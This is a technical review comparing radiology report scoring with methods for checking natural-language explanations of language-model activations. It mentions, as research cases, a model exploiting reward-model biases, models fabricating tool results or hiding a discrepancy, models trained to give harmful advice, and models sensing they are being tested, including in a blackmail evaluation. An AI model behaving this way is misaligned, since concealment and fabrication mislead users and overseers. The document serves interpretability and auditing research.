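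Another warning sign is that 23.4% of 500 reports written by radiologists scored below zero, which is worse than an empty report. Schwartz and colleagues had no one check whether the reports or the beliefs were at fault. But swapping MedGemma-27B for Lingshu-32B changed that share by 15.4 percentage points, while swapping the model that parses the reports changed it by at most 1.8.

The automated image readers available in 2026 were still much less accurate than radiologists. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open systems, two of which were given no image. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, while the systems were right between 50% and 73% of the time.

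Kobayashi and colleagues point out that models trained on incomplete reports learn to under-report findings. If the image reader and the report generator both learned from such reports, they may miss the same findings. RadRef needs no reference to score a report, but the AUC values in the table come from labels extracted from reference reports. Choosing the image reader still requires references or radiologists' rankings.

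### Checking single phrases

A narrower approach checks only what the report asserts. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*. Given an image and one finding from the report, in standardized wording, the model returns the probability that the finding is real and a box showing where it should be.

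Training the model required examples of false findings. These were made by altering real findings from radiologists' reports in three ways: reversing the finding ("edema" became "no edema"), changing its location, or replacing it with one the report didn't mention. This produced more than 27 million false examples. The model learned to place real findings close to their image in a shared vector space and false ones further away, and a small network used these vectors to predict the verdict and the box.

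The model distinguished real findings from false ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on four datasets. Unlike RadRef, it checks location. The researchers extracted the findings from reports by seven generators and calculated each generator's error score twice, once with the model's predictions and once with the true findings and locations. The two sets of scores had a concordance of 0.997, where 1 means identical.

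We probably can't infer much about single reports from that figure. The published scores are averages over all the images in a dataset, so the model could be too harsh on one report and too lenient on another without changing the average. Some of the false training examples are also probably mislabeled, because a replacement finding counts as false if the report doesn't mention it, and Kobayashi and colleagues showed that an unmentioned finding may well be present.

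The method's larger limitation is that it can't detect omissions, so a report consisting of one correct sentence would pass. Mahmood and colleagues leave this problem to future work. RadRef can detect omissions because it checks every finding on its list, whether or not the report mentions it.

### What an equivalent for activations would need

The rest of this section is inference, since none of the radiology studies dealt with activations. To score an explanation of an activation as RadRef scores a report, researchers would need a list of things the activation might contain and an independent way to read each one from the activation.

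A natural choice of reader is a set of probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labeled activations to detect one piece of content. For an activation v, its belief would be

I = 1/(1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A language model would mark each item on the list as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the explanation, and the scoring rule could stay the same.

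For the couplet about the carrot, one probe might detect a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", and another might detect the topic of clothing. If the probes gave these probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 (invented figures), the explanation would gain 0.15 for mentioning the rabbit and lose 0.70 for mentioning the white jacket.

Some evidence from radiology suggests that simple classifiers can score a report against the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested one linear classifier per finding, each trained on the output of a fixed image encoder. On questions that required the image, these classifiers did better than every vision-language model in the study.

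*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker in which an image classifier rates nine findings and a small language model compares the ratings with the report. In 98.5% of cases, the language model correctly judged whether the two agreed, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based program. The classifier's ratings defined the correct answers, so this shows only that a model can compare a text with a set of scores. If the report and the ratings disagree, either one may be wrong.

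Most of the difficulty would be in making the list, since no agreed list exists for activations. RadRef ignores phrases that don't match its list, and a similar method for activations would ignore many of the most specific claims. It might have a probe for Korean history but is unlikely to have one for the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, so the invented reference to that chronicle would not lower the score. Researchers could instead check only the claims that an explanation makes, as Mahmood and colleagues do, but this would not measure omissions.

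Each probe also needs labels, so this method can't provide a probe for content that nobody can label. For a planned word, the label could be the word that the target model goes on to write. For facts about an author, researchers could use texts whose authors are known. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses such essays to test whether explanations reveal a writer's native language.

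The probes should be independent of the verbalizer. A second verbalizer would be a poor check on the first, because it might add the same plausible details from the same general knowledge. A linear probe is too simple to do that, but it can learn the wrong signal. If most of the French people in its training texts live in Paris, a probe for "French" may respond to any mention of the city. Researchers would have to test each probe on texts that contain only one of the two, such as a text about a French person in Lyon or a German in Paris.

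The closest existing work, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), used independent linear probes to check claims in explanations of a small model's activations. The probes separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.82, which rose to 0.96 when Dingeto trained the target model to keep the chosen content easy to read. But the content was simple, mainly whether particular words were present, and the higher figure requires changing the model under study.

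Dingeto also found that when the target model continued training, the accuracy of probes fitted to the earlier version fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the information, and a linear correction fitted to pairs of old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy. A developer who used probes to score explanations during training would have to repeat that correction regularly, or the scores would drop even if the explanations stayed just as accurate.

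## What can an explanation of an activation be checked against?

Nobody can write a reference report for an activation, so researchers check explanations against substitutes. The main ones are facts known in advance, the activation's own numbers, other methods' readings of the activation, and the model's behaviour after an edit. Each substitute tests only some of an explanation's statements, and an explanation can fail a test without being false.

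### Facts known in advance

The simplest thing to check an explanation against is a fact that the activation should contain. Researchers give the target model a text with a known property, or train a secret into the model, and look for that fact in the explanation. The fact is usually one of a few options, so structured-label agreement works well. A language model reads the explanation and picks an option, which is either right or wrong.

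Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests of this kind to follow their NLAs through training. Bazzani and Mossing describe one in which the target model reads about thirty multiple-choice questions. A mark is next to the correct option in every question or next to an incorrect option in every question, and the explanation should reveal which. Scores on the five tests rose during training for three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

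A right answer shows that the explanation contains the fact, although a model that read the input text could often answer too. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the activation may not contain the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. The choice of layer also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The explanations mentioned reward models at a layer just before the model's midpoint. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, they often mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

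Bazzani and Mossing designed tests closer to an auditor's questions, using NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B:

- Latent knowledge. The target model reads a blog post, a passage from an old book or an essay by a non-native speaker of English. The question is the blogger's age group, the book's era or the essayist's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from explanations of four to eight activations than from the text itself.
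- Hint influence. The model sees 31 questions. A mark stands beside the correct option in the first thirty and beside an incorrect one in the last. If the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the misleading mark and see whether the answer changes. A judge must tell from an explanation whether the mark caused the error.
- Fabrication. The model gets a clerical task that a broken tool makes impossible. The researchers keep the cases in which it invents a result without admitting it. A judge then looks for signs in the explanation that the model knows this, such as "mock license records".

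The known facts in these tests are not equally good for checking an explanation. Rerunning the model without the mark shows directly whether the mark mattered. In the fabrication test, the researchers know that the result is invented, but not that the model represents it as invented, so an explanation that doesn't mention the fabrication could still be accurate. Scores on that test also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare versions of their NLA. A test on mathematics problems has the weakest standard. The model must answer without writing out any steps, and an explanation passes if it names a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, even though the model may have used another.

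One test can't replace the others. All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose steeply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words, stayed level on hint influence, and got worse at identifying mathematical techniques and a book's era.

AObench, which Bauer and colleagues released for activation oracles, combines eleven tests. Some have exact answers, such as a secret word, the numbers in an arithmetic problem, or the option the target model would choose if it had to stop reasoning and answer at once. For others, a language model judges whether the oracle's description is specific, or whether it is obviously wrong. Bauer and colleagues warn that these judges are noisy. Their improved training raised the oracle's overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435, but this score averages exact tests with judged ones.

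Their work also shows that scoring only an oracle's answers can miss information in its probabilities. On a yes/no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything, much as the image model answered yes to every question about an X-ray. But the oracle usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when yes was correct than when it wasn't, so its AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing.

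An explanation can also contain the right answer because the explainer tends to give that answer for any activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that each had a secret word, subtracted the original model's activation from each one's, and had an NLA describe the difference. The explanations named the right word for most of the models. However, they mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for every model, so either word is weak evidence even when it is correct. The researchers found this by counting how often each word appeared in explanations of models with other secrets. Any test with a fixed set of answers could use the same control.

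They also tested broader secrets. Three models had learned to give harmful advice, for example on medicine or investments, and an AI agent had to work out from the explanations what had changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, its conclusions scored an average of 2.67 with an NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. The NLA's explanations often mentioned the subject of the advice, but they tended to open with a label for the genre of the text, and the agent mistook these recurring labels for the main signal. The score therefore depended on the agent as well as on the explanations.

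### Choosing from a list of answers

Even when the correct answer is known, evaluators must choose how to ask the oracle for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared two ways of asking on the secret-word test, using four oracles and twenty words. Each word had its own copy of the target model. Each oracle had 6,000 trials, since every word was tested with 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle.

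In the free-text version, the oracle wrote an answer, and a program searched it for one of the twenty words. In the forced-choice version, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle assigned to each of the twenty words and took the most probable as its answer. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Target model | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
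| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Forced choice did better because generic words compete with the right one in free text. Suppose the secret word is "snow", and the oracle gives the generic word "secret" a probability of 0.30, "snow" 0.04, and the other nineteen candidates 0.02 combined. In free text, the oracle will probably write "secret". But when the choice is limited to the twenty candidates, the probability of "snow" rises to 0.04/0.06 ≈ 0.67. In the experiment, almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty words. Forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of those cases.

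Forced choice comes closer to measuring what the oracle can get from the activation, while free text measures what a user would read. A study that reports only forced-choice results could make explanations look more informative than they are.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap with unstated intermediate concepts. For example, a model asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should represent the concept "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". The paper's method proposes candidate concepts and ranks them by how well they match the activation. Across five models, the intended concept was among the top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts. Adding the intended concept to the candidates raised the figure to between 80% and 99%. The known answer is partly an assumption, since a model might have memorized "event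 horizon" without representing "black hole" first.

Forced choice also gives a useful measure of confidence. When Torrielli and colleagues sorted each oracle's answers by the probability of the chosen word, at least 90% of the answers in the higher-probability half were right. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 didn't help. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

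However, someone must supply the list of candidate answers. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, and an oracle forced to choose among the wrong candidates will still pick one. Without a list, the most reliable measure of confidence was how often the oracle gave the same answer in twenty attempts.

### Predicting when a unit fires

Researchers can check descriptions of single units (neurons or features) in a different way, by comparing the firing that a description predicts with the unit's actual activations.

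*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Then, using only the description, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI's summary of the same name covers 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

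In detection scoring, a language model receives the description and a set of texts, and has to pick out the texts that made the unit fire. This takes less compute than predicting a value for every token.

Precision and recall measure different errors in a description. Precision is the share of inputs covered by the description that make the unit fire, and recall is the share of inputs that make the unit fire that the description covers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that fires on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron fires on the first three. The F1 scores in the table were added for this report.

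| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A common way to check a description of a neuron is to show people only the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, so for a neuron that fires on pets, the description "animal" would pass even though it is too broad. Measuring only precision isn't enough either, because "cat" would pass even though it is too narrow.

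Two sanity checks test whether a score falls when a correct description is made too narrow or too broad. The first randomly deletes half the labels that mark where the concept is present, and the second adds labels. Passing both is a minimum requirement for a good score, but only five of 18 scores did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do either).

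AUC was among the scores that failed, probably because most units rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those 10 and 10 others. Half of its predictions that the unit will fire are wrong, but it correctly rules out 9,980 of the 9,990 texts on which the unit doesn't fire. As a yes/no predictor it has an AUC above 0.999, while its F1 is 0.67. This problem didn't arise on the sycophancy test, where AUC succeeded, because that test apparently had about as many yes answers as no answers.

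Correlation itself passed, but simulation scoring in its original form failed because of how Bills and colleagues chose their texts. They used five texts on which the neuron fired strongly and five random ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the score will reflect this only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction n of all texts contain it, the probability is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n for small n. For n = 0.1%, it is about 0.5%.

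The research group EleutherAI likewise considers simulation scoring biased toward recall. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random texts will seldom contain "stop" in another context to reveal this. Detection scoring would probably have the same weakness unless researchers deliberately included such near misses.

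Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that the description covers, and the researchers tested whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of texts for strings that made the neuron fire and checked whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" didn't fire on one "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

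A unit may also respond to a concept without affecting how the model uses it. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of certain neurons with their values from the same prompt about 2000. If those neurons represent the year and the model uses them, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen by how closely their firing matched the relevant words did much better, so at least part of the problem lay in the descriptions. But no single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour on any task, so even an accurate description of one neuron may explain little about how the model reaches its answers.

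An explanation of a single activation makes no prediction about other texts, so these tests don't apply to it directly. It can still predict what the target model will do next, as with the explanation that mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. An NLA's reconstructor predicts the activation's numbers from the explanation, but that raises problems of its own.

### Radiology reports written from feature labels

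One system brings the two fields together. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, used feature descriptions to write radiology reports and scored the reports with RadFact. Their system, SAE-Rad, works in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns a chest X-ray into a single vector.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features (here 49,152), represents the vector as a combination of only a few of them.
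3. To label a feature, a language model reads the radiologists' reports on the images that activate it most and describes what they share. The labels are written once and then reused.
4. For a new X-ray, a language model turns the labels of the active features into a report.

On MIMIC-CXR, SAE-Rad's reports had a RadFact F1 of 37.2 out of 100. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 30.0, and the specialized generator MAIRA-2 scored 50.4. On BLEU-4, SAE-Rad scored lower than the copied reports, 1.9 to 3.1. This fits the earlier evidence on word overlap, since SAE-Rad was not trained to imitate the wording of the reference reports.

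The RadFact score is some evidence that the labels as a group are informative. If they had nothing to do with the images, the reports generated from them would be unlikely to score higher than reports copied from a similar patient. But the score can't show whether a particular label is right. For example, a feature might respond to breathing tubes. Patients with tubes often have effusions too, so the reports used to label the feature will mention both, and the language model might call it "pleural effusion". On new images with a tube, the generated report will often be right about the effusion, so the wrong label will raise the RadFact score.

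RadFact also measures whether a report matches what a radiologist saw in the image, which can differ from what the vector contains. If the encoder misses a small effusion, labels that describe the vector accurately will produce a report without one, and RadFact will count an omission. The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the labels. In a separate comparison, giving the system the indication for the X-ray raised its F1 from 32.7 to 35.2, and adding the patient's earlier reports raised it to 38.5.

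Abdulaal and colleagues tested the labels "pacemaker" and "cardiomegaly" more directly. They turned each feature up or down, converted the result back into an image vector, and used an image generator to produce the corresponding X-ray. The pacemaker or enlarged heart appeared and disappeared as expected from the labels. Testing thousands of features this way would be laborious. It would be easier to run each feature on images with expert labels and calculate the precision and recall of its description, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons. The paper doesn't report such a test.

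### Readings by other methods

If two different methods find the same thing in an activation, each makes the other more credible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the features active in an activation generally supported the NLA's explanation of it. But a feature for rhyming verse would support an explanation that predicts a rhyme whether or not the rhyme is right. The two methods also aren't entirely independent, because language models usually write the feature labels, a problem that linear probes avoid.

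Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output, can test a claim about how the model reached an answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active at the tool's result.

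The explanation at the reported answer also referred to deception. The earlier explanations didn't, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Features for final digits can't show whether that interpretation is right, so the graph confirmed only part of the explanation.

Explanations can also be checked against evidence from outside the model, such as its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. In four other transcripts, the explanations also referred to the language of the answer in advance, and almost never to other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer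 left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This finding strongly supports the overall theme of the explanations, but it doesn't confirm their individual statements.

### Editing the explanation

A reconstructor makes it possible to test an explanation by changing it. In the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited explanation into two vectors. If Δ is the difference between them, the researchers changed the activation h at the line break to

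h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. If the original explanation is right about the planned rhyme, the model should now plan a different one.

The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Some of its lines were garbled, however. When the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstructed one instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. As with planted facts, a failed edit may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

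An edit could also succeed because adding a vector associated with mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token in the formula and applied the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit didn't include any particular answer, so it must have acted through something closer to the model's understanding of the reward. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment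 through Anthropic's public interface.

These experiments support the edited statements as a group. They provide no evidence for the white jacket, which stayed in the explanation throughout. Editing only the jacket wouldn't settle whether it is in the activation, because a detail can be present there without affecting the next line.

### Beliefs that nobody can observe

Some of the most important statements in an explanation are about what the model believes, and no one can plant or look up the right answer for these. For example, a model may believe it is taking a safety test, which could make its good behaviour misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken this belief and checked whether their measurement moved in the expected direction.

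For each transcript, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and had a grader look for statements that the model was being tested. One such statement was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

They tried three changes:

- Tests or real use. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output.
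- Steering. The researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share.
- Realism. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

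The results show that the measurement tends to change with the belief, but they don't show how strong the belief is. The share of flagged transcripts also depends on how many tokens researchers sample. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 tokens each and 18% with 200. Sampling can also miss a belief. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, using the NLA led to fewer flagged transcripts than using the model's own statements, apparently because those statements took up only a small part of a long response.

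Prompt style could also explain two of the changes. Test prompts look different from real requests, and rewriting them makes them look more alike. A verbalizer that only recognized the style of a test would produce the same pattern, even if the model had inferred nothing from that style. One flagged explanation described a text as "Consistent with swebench task format", after a well-known coding benchmark, which could reflect a belief about being tested or just describe the genre. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But it adds the idea of a test to the activations that the NLA reads, so it shows that the NLA can detect the idea when it is there, not that the model had it without steering.

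## Can an explanation of an activation be scored claim by claim?

Planted facts and edits test one statement at a time, but a single NLA explanation can easily make ten. Radiology judges such as RadMatch score reports with multiple findings by extracting the findings, matching them to a reference report and grading the differences. Interpretability researchers have adopted much of this method, but their judges usually use the text that the target model was reading instead of a reference report.

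### Error rates for claims about the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, listed the checkable claims in each explanation, decided whether the passage supported them, and sorted them by specificity. "The passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty" is a theme, "it mentions a figure named Jungjong" names an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report that 64% of theme claims, 28% of entity claims and 24% of detail claims were correct. Theme claims score higher partly because a broad claim is true of more texts than a narrow one.

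Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also explained the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated a claim from the final one. Recurring claims were more often true. But the explanations aren't independent evidence, because one verbalizer wrote them all about the same text. The verbalizer's habits also recur, as "book" did in explanations of models with other secret words. Themes probably recur more than quotations too, so recurrence may show little more than that a claim is broad.

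Smaller models have done worse. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 split its explanations of 1,000 texts into claims and score each from 0 to 1, with lenient partial credit. The average score was 21% after the warm start, in which the NLA learns from summaries of texts, and fell to 7.6% by the end of training. They call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because it may still misdescribe what the model computed.

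*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge for each of three qualities that a single score would mix. The first judge sees the source text and the explanation, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. It must quote the source for the first two labels. The second sees only the explanation and answers questions about the source, such as its topic or tense. The third looks for unclear, inconsistent or repetitive writing. The table gives the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

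| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Share of the explanation they occupy | Questions about the source answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

Explanations can be mostly false and still informative. In one example, the source text contains the real name of a performer who uses a stage name. The explanation offers several invented names instead, but a reader can still tell from it that the text is about somebody's real name. The judge also picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, using only the explanations.

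Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs with a different reward, a method they call Flow-NLA. For Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of claims were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 77.8% when they repeated the standard training. Both methods' explanations were about equally useful for answering questions.

The percentage of claims that are supported is hard to compare across studies. Lek and colleagues found support for 16.3% of the claims from their standard NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, about twice the 7.6% that Zhang and Turner reported, but the two studies used different training data, judges and rules for partial credit.

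### Vague explanations make fewer errors

If a score counts only false claims, the safest explanation is one that conveys almost nothing. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a test which accepts any true statement "can therefore be won by saying nothing". For example, "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it would never count as false.

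When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer of them, apparently by becoming vaguer. One source text announces a Korean language event whose winner gets Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA's explanation placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalized NLA described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is unlikely to be false but would fit thousands of texts.

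They had more success when they applied the reward only in the last 50 training steps, with instructions to give vague statements almost no credit. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while the judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. But the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

AObench scores activation oracles separately on hallucination and vagueness. Its hallucination score averages four tests of whether a description is obviously wrong and whether the oracle identifies the subject area, notices missing information, and can name the numbers in a sum, so it is not the share of claims that are true. Bauer and colleagues raised this score from 68.8% to 84.6%, where higher is better, and a chance-adjusted specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination at first got worse when they added training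 data that made the answers more specific. They attribute this to specific falsehoods being easier to catch, so some of the older oracle's apparent accuracy may have come from vagueness.

A verbalizer can also avoid false details by leaving details out. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer called AVPO to reconstruct the source text from the activation at its last token. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. Training rewarded AVPO for preserving the gist, preserving a detail, and matching the proper nouns and numbers in the source. The last reward matters because optimizing for gist alone made names and numbers less accurate. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored 0.59 on questions about gist and 0.62 on questions about details, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best earlier method.

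Zhao and colleagues then tested it on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each with the patient's name. The F1 scores in the table are hand calculations that count an invented name as a false positive and any missed patient's name as a false negative.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 0.09 |
| UAV, another trained verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 0.08 |
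| AVPO | 3% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |

LatentQA has the highest F1, although it gives nine patients in ten a false name. AVPO usually gives no name, which most readers would surely prefer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because they receive a question that prompts an answer, while AVPO generates its text before it receives any question.

Denamganaï proposes a measure of how much a true claim conveys:

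I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations of which claim c is true. "The model is processing text" has μ = 1 and I = 0. If one activation in 100 comes from a poem, "this is a poem" has I = −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If one in 10,000 comes from a poem about a carrot, that claim has I ≈ 9.2. An error count gives all three the same perfect score when they are true.

### The rabbit couplet, claim by claim

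Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the whole explanation for the carrot couplet. The target model had read "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the line break after it, and then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The table lists the explanation's main claims and gives each a verdict in RadMatch's style. The table is a hand-made illustration, and its verdicts come from neither paper.

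| Claim in the explanation | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The text is a limerick or similar comic poem | input | partial (it is a couplet) |
| Someone grabs a carrot | input | correct |
| He eats it | input | spurious |
| The heading is "Foolish poetry!" | input | incorrect |
| Someone asks for help with rhymes | input | spurious |
| A line mentions a white jacket | input | spurious |
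| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | input | incorrect |
| The next line will probably mention a rabbit | model's output | correct |
| It will reveal that the character is a rabbit | model's output | partial (it compares his hunger to a rabbit's) |

RadMatch counts partial matches towards precision. Precision is 2/7 ≈ 0.29 on the seven claims about the input and 4/9 ≈ 0.44 with the two predictions included. A judge that saw only the input, and treated everything missing from it as false, would mark both predictions wrong, giving a precision of 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

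The claim about the last word is false, since the input ends in "grab it", but it can still be useful. "Rabbit" is the rhyme the model was about to write, and the mistake may come from that plan. RadMatch's verdict is correct about the text but misleading for a reader who wants to know what the model is planning.

The result also depends on how the judge splits the text. The explanation misquotes the line about the carrot in five ways. If each misquotation counted as a separate error, precision on the input would fall to 2/12 ≈ 0.17. RadMatch's matching step could reduce this problem by linking all five to the one real line.

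### Claims about what the model thinks

Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the activation settles, and truths about the model's whole computation, including its plans and intentions. An activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every computation that could have produced that activation. Only truths about the input can be checked without already knowing what is in the model. For example, reading the input passage can refute the claim that the passage quotes a certain chronicle, but not the claim that the model suspects a test.

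Auditors care most about claims of the second sort, but the published error rates leave them out. Lek and colleagues' judge does not assess predictions about future text or claims about hidden computation. Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy score covers only claims about the text, not predictions or uncheckable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results describe only claims about the input. A false-claim rate, whether 76% or much lower, therefore doesn't measure how often statements about the model's beliefs are false.

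We might expect such statements to be less reliable because, in the warm start, the verbalizer imitates summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text but had no access to the activation. Opus could describe the text accurately, but it could only guess what the target model was thinking. But Denamganaï notes that a model might encode an intention more distinctly than the details of its input, in which case a verbalizer could describe the intention more accurately. No one has the labels to settle this in general.

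A judge that checks an explanation against the input can also be wrong about what the activation holds. In Bazzani and Mossing's native-language test, no essay states or directly implies the writer's first language. The judge might therefore mark "the writer's first language is Korean" as unsupported, even when the claim is true and the NLA decoded it from the activation. A claim that contradicts the text may also describe the activation correctly, if the target model misread the text.

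A judge scoring explanations of activations should therefore label contradicted and unsupported claims separately, because a contradicted claim is false as a description of the text, while an unsupported one may still be true. Lek and colleagues record both labels but add the two counts together in their main measure.

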